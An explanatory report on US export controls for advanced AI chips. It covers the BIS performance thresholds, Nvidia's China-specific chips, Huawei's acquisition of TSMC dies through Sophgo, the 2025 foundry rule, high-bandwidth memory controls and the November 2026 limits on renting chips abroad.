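# US export controls on AI chips: thresholds, licences, smuggling enforcement and limits on renting chips abroad

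## How US chip export controls work

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications at once, and these make up most of the computation in training and running large AI models. The best known are the data-centre processors made by Nvidia, a Californian company, and its H100 is the usual basis for comparison. The restrictions are export controls, which means a company needs the government's permission before it sends the goods to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods that also have military uses.

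Officials' stated reasons for the controls have changed over time. In the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wrote mostly about weapons and repression. It said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, a legal alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, described continued US leadership in AI as BIS's primary concern. By December 2024, the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

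Whether an export control succeeds depends on its aim. A weapons laboratory can do a great deal with one supercomputer, so a modest number of smuggled chips could defeat a control meant to stop it. An AI company trying to match the best American models needs far more chips, so a control could still hold it back even if some were smuggled.

### The argument for withholding chips

As a policy about AI, the controls rest on four steps.

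1. Training and running the most capable ("frontier") AI models takes very large numbers of advanced chips.
2. A few firms in the United States and allied countries design and make those chips, along with the machines for making them.
3. If those firms may not supply China, Chinese developers will have much less computing power than they want.
4. With less computing power, they will build weaker models, or build the same models later.

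Each of these is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false, and the cases below bear on all of them.

AI developers need chips today, but nobody knows how much that need could shrink. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from less hardware, and people who think this makes the export controls ineffective usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

In 2022, the supply of advanced AI chips depended on a few companies. Nvidia designed the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan made them, and the Dutch company ASML built the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Nagpal argues in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)* that a strategy of controlling such choke points works only as long as American technology dominates the supply chain. Export controls may weaken that dominance, because a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to learn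 to make them. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, is the company to watch for signs of this.

Whether a ban on chip sales causes a shortage depends mostly on enforcement. Chips are small, expensive and easy to resell, and they can be used remotely from another country.

The link from chip shortages to weaker models is the hardest part of the argument to test, because nobody can observe a China that bought chips freely after 2022. If the argument is right, Chinese models should lag behind American ones, but money, talent and an earlier start could also produce that gap.

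### When a sale needs a licence

Most American exports need no licence. BIS tells companies to work out whether a particular export needs one by assessing what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

Whether an export is restricted depends first on the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of sensitive good an entry with a code. The 2022 rule added entry 3A090 for chips above certain performance thresholds and 4A090 for computers that contain them. To prevent evasion, BIS applied the same restrictions to powerful chips that fall under other entries, for example because they perform encryption.

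The requirement at first applied only to China. In October 2023 BIS extended it to many more countries because it had seen Chinese organisations use third countries to obtain restricted goods. By the autumn of 2026 the list had about 40 countries, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts it at about 45 after that November's additions. The requirement covers shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside the same foreign country.

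Two tests apply to the end user. The first is whether it is on the Entity List, where BIS names foreign organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, decides who is listed. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The second test is where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's office in Europe counts as Chinese.

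Goods that normally need no licence can require one because of their end use. For example, exporters could ordinarily send certain replacement parts to China without a licence, but the 2022 rule required one if the exporter knew that the part was for a supercomputer there.

A dealer selling one H100 server to a Danish hospital needs no licence. The dealer does need one if the buyer is the Danish subsidiary of a Chinese company. Since 19 November 2026, the dealer has also needed one if the buyer is a data centre in Denmark that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Selling the server to a hospital in Vietnam requires a licence because of the destination alone.

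When BIS explained its limits on American help for Chinese chipmaking in 2022, it said that China deliberately blurs the line between its civilian and military sectors, so that a supplier often cannot tell which use it is serving. This is a reasonable case for controlling the item itself, although controlling only military uses would be simpler and cheaper for industry. Controlling the item also affects a great many buyers with no military connection.

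### How BIS decides, and what exporters must know

How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends on the standard BIS uses to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from a refusal, and the applicant has to show why its case is an exception. Under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs the facts of each application without presuming either outcome. BIS also uses a presumption of approval, which has covered most advanced-chip sales to the United Arab Emirates since 2026.

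The 2022 rule placed most applications for China under the presumption of denial. The exception was chipmaking equipment for plants in China owned by companies from the US or certain partner countries. For these applications, BIS considered the level of the technology, the plant's customers and its compliance plans. BIS expected the new chip entries to add about 1,600 applications a year. Before denying a licence, BIS sends the applicant a letter explaining why it intends to do so, and the applicant has 45 days to persuade BIS otherwise.

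The government can allow or block trade in a chip by changing the standard for reviewing licence applications, without changing the performance thresholds. Because licensing depends on that standard, a published rule can leave companies unsure whether they will get a licence. The November 2026 controls on data centres provide for case-by-case review, which Legal 500 takes to mean that BIS is willing to grant licences, but BIS did not set out the factors it will weigh.

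Many of the rules on end users, end uses and goods made abroad apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the facts that trigger them. By contrast, a company that ships an H100 from California to Shenzhen needs a licence whatever it believes about the buyer. The knowledge requirement matters in cases of diversion (the movement of a legally sold item to a buyer or place that no licence covers), because diversion usually depends on paperwork that looks innocent.

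"Knowledge" has a broad legal meaning. Besides certainty, it covers "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, and officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the evidence. Declining to ask why a six-month-old trading company wants a thousand servers therefore does not protect a seller. In July 2025 an American exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution with BIS and the Justice Department over sales to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) reports that BIS's part of the resolution depended on what the company had reason to know as well as what it actually knew. The November 2026 rule goes further by treating a supplier as knowing of a prohibited use if a data centre will not supply information about its customers, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department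 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Goods made outside the United States

All this would be of little use if American law stopped at American goods, because the chips in question mostly come out of factories in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. It brings a foreign-made item under the EAR if the item descends from American technology in either of two ways:

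- the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as design software;
- the item comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of US technology, or in which some essential piece of production or testing equipment is.

An H100 qualifies on both counts, because Nvidia designs it in California and TSMC makes it in a plant that contains American machines. Even a chip with no American designer would normally qualify because of the machines used to make it.

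Once a foreign-made chip comes under the EAR, whether its sale needs a licence depends on the same four questions as for an American chip: item, destination, end user and end use. In 2022 the version of the rule for advanced chips covered foreign-made ones only if the seller knew they were going to China, alone or inside another product. BIS widened it in 2023 to match the longer list of countries and to cover Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, and in January 2025 it made the scope worldwide. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the regulation that had introduced the worldwide scope but kept the scope itself, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

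The rule is stricter for some organisations. In 2022 BIS added a footnote to the existing Entity List entries of 28 Chinese organisations, including national supercomputing centres and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. For these buyers, the rule covers foreign-made goods derived from the listed US technology, even if the goods fall far below the performance thresholds.

The US also applies this logic to chips designed in China. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend chips, risked violating the EAR, and told companies to check first that the supplier had the necessary authorisations. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises the guidance. The US government was claiming a say over how a Chinese company's chips are used outside the United States, which may be hard to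 enforce where no American company or ally is involved.

### Four routes to computing power

A Chinese developer that wants advanced computing power has four ways to get it, and a different instrument bears on each.

A buyer can legally get chips above the thresholds only with a licence, so its access depends on current politics in Washington. Sales of chips below the thresholds usually need no licence, which gives Nvidia a reason to design chips that fall just short of them. The government can still require a licence for a particular chip or for a buyer on the Entity List.

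A buyer blocked by the export controls can buy smuggled chips, which typically pass through a company in a third country that misstates who will use them. The US government prosecutes smugglers and sends officials to check that goods are where the exporter said they would be. There are also proposals for chips that report their own location.

Chinese companies can use chips made in China, so BIS has controlled chipmaking equipment from the start. It described the October 2023 rules as restricting China's ability both to purchase and to manufacture advanced chips.

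A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in a data centre abroad, in Malaysia for example, and use them over a network. For years this was largely lawful because BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the EAR, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. The November 2026 rule is an attempt to limit such rentals, and BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls on physical shipments.

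Renting chips abroad, smuggling them and buying Chinese-made ones are partial substitutes, so pressure on one route tends to move demand to the others. From the American point of view, renting is the least bad of the three, because the cloud provider can cut off access and a government can press the provider to do so. Smuggled chips are beyond US control once they arrive, and buying Chinese-made chips helps fund the next generation of them.

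### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on advanced chips, servers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on chipmaking extend the controls to weaker chips and more countries.
- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need.
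- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the "AI Diffusion Rule", sets a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips.
- January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightens the checks that contract chipmakers must run on their customers.
- April 2025: the government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fall below the thresholds.
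- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: the "Affiliates Rule" extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones.
- November 2025: after trade talks with China, BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule until 10 November 2026, as Swanson (2025) reports in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.
- January 2026: BIS moves applications to sell China the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
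- July 2026: BIS amends its country groups in favour of the United Arab Emirates.
- November 2026: BIS restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adds five countries to the licence list and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

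## The 2022 and 2023 performance thresholds

BIS sets performance levels in entry 3A090, and any chip that reaches them needs a licence, whoever designed it. If BIS listed chips by name instead, a manufacturer could change a product slightly and sell it under another name. To work out whether a chip qualifies, exporters must use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

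Choosing what to measure is the harder problem. An AI chip's usefulness depends on both how fast it does arithmetic and how fast data reaches it, because it can't do arithmetic while it waits for data. Some of the data comes from the chip's own memory, at a rate called memory bandwidth, and some comes from other chips over a link called an interconnect.

### The October 2022 test

In October 2022 BIS controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Its arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. BIS gave the example that a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

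Including the interconnect made sense because developers train a large model by splitting the work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. Slow links delay the whole group, while a chip working alone or with a few others hardly needs fast links.

The two levels lay at or just below the performance of the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100. Because a chip had to reach both, Nvidia could make a version for China by lowering either one, and it chose the interconnect. The A800 was an A100 with slower links, and the H800 was an H100 with slower links. Nvidia's published specifications give these figures:

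| Chip | Arithmetic (threshold 4,800) | Interconnect, gigabytes a second (threshold 600) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could sell China the H800, a chip with more than three times the threshold level of arithmetic performance. The H800 had less than half the H100's interconnect speed, which made it worse for training, but programmers can recover some of the lost performance by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less, as DeepSeek did. After a year, BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to controlled ones.

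### The October 2023 test

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that this was the very parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. BIS kept the arithmetic level of 4,800 and made it sufficient on its own, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under control. (The rule is not quite consistent here. In reply to a commenter, BIS wrote that it was retaining the interconnect parameter, but the new text of 3A090 leaves it out, and only a much less restrictive entry still has it.)

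BIS also tidied up the arithmetic measure, because companies had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts multiply-accumulates, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

Chipmakers could avoid a threshold on TPP alone by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the threshold of 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's dies, the pieces of silicon that carry its circuits. Cutting a chip into quarters divides both TPP and area by four, so the density stays the same. Putting the quarters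 back together on one circuit board would not avoid the TPP threshold, because exporters must count the chips on a board together, according to CSET.

Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors (roughly the 16-nanometre generation and later) count towards the area. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower a chip's performance density by attaching a large piece of cheap, older-generation silicon.

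For data-centre chips, the two measures together produced these tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification to BIS |
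| All other combinations | | No licence under this entry |

In the notification tiers, an exporter tells BIS about a sale in advance, and the government decides within 25 days whether the sale needs a licence. BIS described the density threshold in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 but found that this alone would restrict gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. Density lets BIS distinguish a new, efficient chip from an old one with the same TPP. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt from the control below a TPP of 4,800 and need only a notification above it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, was powerful enough to need a notification.

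### TPP for the H100 and the H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits the new test closely, as a comparison with the H100 shows. The H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS does not count the gain from sparsity, so it uses half that figure, or 1,979 trillion.

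1. Without sparsity, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.
2. Data sheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so this is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates.
3. TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.
4. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, and the doubled bit length gives the same result. If the results differed, the exporter would have to use the highest.
5. The die measures about 814 square millimetres, so the density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

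The H20 performs 148 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368. On a die of the same size, its performance density is about 2.9.

The notification tiers start at a TPP of 2,400, or at a performance density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 falls about 1 per cent below the 2,400 TPP threshold and about 9 per cent below the density threshold, so Nvidia did not even have to notify BIS before shipping it.

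The way BIS counts die area helped keep the H20 below the performance density threshold. CSET reports that, at a briefing in November 2023, a Commerce Department official said exporters should count the whole area of each logic die. The H20 does 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic on the same amount of silicon, and the silicon that contributes nothing to TPP still lowers the density.

This trick has limits, because a chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need more than 2,500 square millimetres of advanced silicon to stay out of the notification tiers, about three times the area of the H100's die. The density limits allow such a design, but the manufacturer would have to pay for a lot of idle silicon.

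### What the H20 kept

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H20 a degraded version of the H200, which has over six times its processing power. But Nvidia cut the memory much less than the processing power, and the H20 still has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35). It also matches the H100's interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice that of the H800. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* notes that Nvidia preserved this speed while designing around the restrictions. Nvidia could do so because BIS had dropped interconnect speed from its thresholds.

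Memory bandwidth matters most when a model generates text. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each weight.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. For each token, an H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, and nearly all of the H100's extra arithmetic capacity goes unused.

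In practice, companies serve many users at once. The chip reads the weights once for the whole group but does separate arithmetic for each user. On the figures above, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. This rough estimate leaves out the need to store and reread data for each conversation, which favours the H20, and the processing of users' prompts, which favours the H100.

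Training is like serving a very large number of requests at once, because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. Arithmetic speed then limits how fast training runs, and matching one H100 takes between six and seven H20s.

Neither the 2022 test nor the 2023 test could restrict a chip for its memory bandwidth. The 2022 test covered traffic between a chip and other chips "other than volatile memories", which excluded traffic between the chip and its memory. The 2023 test doesn't measure data movement at all. In April 2025, the government used a letter to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20 and any other chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. It later relaxed the requirement for the H20.

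### Why inference chips became more important

This gap seemed tolerable in 2023. The controls were aimed at training frontier models, which then meant mostly pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Running a finished model, known as inference, seemed a commercial matter.

Reasoning models changed that because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each question takes much more inference. Developers also came to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is inference, so a chip that is good at inference can help produce a better model as well as serve an existing one.

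ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues on these grounds that US policy had concentrated on pre-training and should now restrict China's capacity for inference too. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar case in an interview, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia-China H20 chip saga, Middle East AI deals* (2025). He also cited synthetic data, which developers generate with one model to train another.

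Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* defends the older distinction. He argues that China would still lack the chips to build a competitive frontier model if the United States exported only H20s. He also thinks a ban would signal to China that the United States wants to hold back Chinese growth in general, whereas earlier policy was to stop China from building frontier AI. AI Frontiers opposes the exports but partly agrees with him about the chip. It expects the exports to mainly affect deployment, by letting Chinese companies serve more users and run many more AI agents at the same time.

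Leicht's technical claim depends on how many chips China gets. According to the summary of his interview, Fist puts H20 sales to China in 2024 at roughly 1 million. The H20 is a poor chip for pre-training, but in arithmetic performance alone, that many equal about 150,000 H100s, enough for a very large training run if one company had them all and could supply the extra power and space. Buyers have also not limited their use to inference. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, installed H20s in a facility that it had used to train a large model, and considers this very likely a breach of the separate controls on supercomputers.

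### Fixed and moving thresholds

BIS set the threshold for total processing performance (TPP) at 4,800 in 2022 and left it there in 2023. That is 96 per cent of the A100's TPP, 30 per cent of the H100's, and 13 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's later B200, which is about 36,000. If the threshold stays the same as chips improve, the gap between what American companies can buy and what Nvidia can freely sell to China will widen.

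That was the intention. One commenter on the 2022 rule quoted Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, as saying that the old approach of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" no longer suited the times and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". The old approach amounts to a moving threshold that lets China buy, for example, chips that are two generations old. Chinese buyers stay the same number of generations behind, but the chips they are allowed to buy keep improving, and so do the models they can train.

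Under a fixed threshold, manufacturers can profit from chips that stay just below it but are strong in whatever the regulator did not measure. The potential profit grows as the gap between the threshold and the best chips widens. A fixed threshold also comes to cover ordinary products as they improve, and BIS exempted gaming chips partly to keep the control from spreading to more of them over time. A threshold for each chip does not limit how many chips a customer buys.

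In the 2023 rule, BIS asked for comments on a way around that last problem. A manufacturer might build sets of up to, say, 256 AI chips that communicate quickly with each other but at no more than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside the set. Tamper-resistant hardware in each chip would hold a key that identifies it to the others. A customer could then train small and medium-sized models but could not join many sets together to train a frontier model. BIS could exempt these chips from the control. This would address the quantity of chips more directly than the density threshold does, but it would not restrict inference, which a customer can easily divide among separate sets.

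According to CSET, the Biden administration expected to need new rules every year. Annual updates are a reasonable way to keep up with the technology, but they also let companies sell a redesigned chip for about a year before the next update.

### Buying before the rules take effect

The 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on the day of their release, and the new chip entries took effect two weeks later. One commenter asked BIS to allow more time between announcing future rules and putting them into effect. BIS agreed that a delay can reduce confusion but warned against a long one, saying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire important chipmaking tools.

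The 2023 rule gave exporters about a month, until 17 November. But Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it on 23 October that the licence requirement for its strongest data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800, applied immediately. The earlier date put large sales at risk. The Financial Times had reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

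The period before an announcement matters more than the weeks after it, because a ban cannot recover chips that customers already have. The A800 was on sale for about a year and the H20 for longer, and buyers could see that each might be banned next. The Institute for Progress counted over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, awaiting export to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies in 2025. Had they all arrived, they would have added the arithmetic capacity of about 194,000 H100s, and the equivalent of rather more H100s for generating text. CSET expected the 2023 rule to make Chinese companies rely on chips they had stockpiled, at least in the short term.

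### Objections from industry

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and answered them in the text of the 2023 rule. Some were about complexity, and one commenter wrote that only a few specialists could understand the rule and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

One commenter argued that sales in China pay for research in the United States, so losing them could weaken the companies that the policy relies on. BIS agreed that trade with China was important and said it had kept the controls narrow for that reason, but it would not let such concerns deter it from protecting national security. It did not estimate the lost revenue or the effect on research.

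Another commenter expected that foreign companies would avoid American technology to escape the foreign direct product rule. BIS declined to narrow the rule but said it would watch for signs of such avoidance.

The most far-reaching objection was that the controls had already given Chinese suppliers a significant boost. BIS conceded that the controls might give Chinese companies an opening, but argued that it had aimed them at "key gateway items" that China needs and does not make for itself. It also asked the public for information about what Chinese companies could produce. BIS's argument is sound only while China cannot make enough good AI chips of its own.

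## Huawei's chips and the controls on chipmaking

Huawei has come closer than any other Chinese company to supplying AI chips in quantity, but its Ascend processors have depended heavily on foreign factories. Huawei designs the chips and relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. TSMC made them until 2020, when the United States barred foundries that use American technology from supplying Huawei without a licence. Huawei then turned to SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, whose factories are less advanced than TSMC's. It also got chips from TSMC through another company.

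### Dies from TSMC

A foundry prints many copies of a chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into dies. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer related to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, ordered from TSMC a die that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo was not on the Entity List, so TSMC could lawfully make it chips that stayed below the performance thresholds, as Clarke points out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

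The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened an Ascend 910B and found components made by TSMC. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

By then Huawei had a large stockpile. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* relays a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei now had all of them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts the number at about 2.9 million, from roughly $500 million of wafers, according to a news report copied on the industry forum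 SemiWiki.

Huawei's next chip, the 910C, combines two of these dies, so the stockpile would be enough for between 1 million and 1.45 million 910Cs if every die worked. Huawei rates the 910C at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800, or 81 per cent of the H100's. On that basis, the dies could provide the arithmetic capacity of 800,000 to 1.2 million H100s, four to six times what the H20s awaiting export in 2025 would have added.

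Huawei was still using the stockpile of TSMC dies long after TSMC cut off Sophgo. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. TSMC began an internal investigation. CSIS calls the shipments a violation of US export controls, but TSMC's own liability depends partly on whether the dies exceeded the thresholds. If they did, TSMC needed a licence to send them to a Chinese company, whatever it believed about the buyer. If they did not, the question is whether TSMC had reason to know that they were for Huawei.

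### The foundry rule

The Sophgo case exposed a weakness in the 2023 rules, which left foundries to rely largely on what customers told them about a chip's performance. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS said that a contract may forbid the foundry from examining the customer's design file, and that it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway. In 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. By 2025 it accepted that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the thresholds. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful.

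BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip under entry 3A090. The same goes for companies that package and test chips. They can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the transistor count is low.
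- A packaging company on a list approved by BIS does the work and gives the same attestation.

A low count means fewer than 30 billion transistors in the whole package, so splitting a chip into smaller dies doesn't help customers stay under the limit. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS chose this measure because manufacturers can check it by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million, so 30 billion transistors take up about 330 square millimetres, two-fifths of the area of an H100's die.

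"Approved" designers are companies that a committee of US officials has vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. "Authorized" designers have not been vetted this way, but they must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, with no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a questionnaire on each such customer, covering, for example, whether a freight company appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

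From 13 April 2026, a designer was to keep its authorization only if it applied for approved status, and then for no more than 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

These rules would probably have stopped Sophgo from supplying Huawei, which needed loose dies to put in its own packages. A Chinese company cannot be approved or authorized, so Sophgo would have had to leave the packaging to TSMC or an approved company. A front company in Taiwan or an allied country would be harder to catch, because it could claim authorized status before any US official had vetted it. BIS might notice such a company from the quarterly reports, but only if they are accurate.

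### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule on data centres also removed the two attestation routes for any designer that is in a country on the licence list or has its ultimate parent there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These designers now generally have to be approved or authorized. The list includes China and the five countries that BIS added that month: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

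For Chinese companies, which can be neither, the new rule in effect replaces the performance threshold with a limit on the manufacturing process. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could make a small camera chip for a Chinese firm on a 7-nanometre process, package it, attest that it had few transistors and ship it without a licence. Under the new rule, TSMC apparently has no way to overcome the presumption, so the camera chip needs a licence as if it were an AI chip.

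BIS also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging companies that supply chips above the 3A090 thresholds for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. The requirement affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and expects immediate disruption for those without approved status. An Israeli start-up may therefore have to wait for a licence before TSMC can deliver its AI chip, even if all its customers are American.

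### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as logic dies for each AI chip. HBM is a stack of memory dies connected by thousands of vertical wires and placed next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

Until late 2024, US controls on AI hardware concentrated on processors, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls. The new entry, 3A090.c, covers memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a level that all HBM then in production exceeded. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made in South Korea.

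Again, the control came after Huawei had built up stocks. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites a CSIS report that Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production. The 910Cs that TechInsights opened contained HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix, although both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. HBM2E is a generation older than the HBM3 in the H100.

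Patel expected China to run short of HBM by the end of 2025 as its stockpile ran out. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the obvious replacement supplier. Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* (2026) reports that CXMT planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but was still doing trial runs that spring. By then, the three foreign suppliers were preparing to mass-produce HBM4.

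By November, according to reports relayed in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), CXMT had begun risk production of HBM3E, meaning early runs before a process is proven. Downing found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. Huawei now ships HBM under its own name without disclosing who makes it. It may have a new Chinese supplier, or it may still be using up foreign memory dies.

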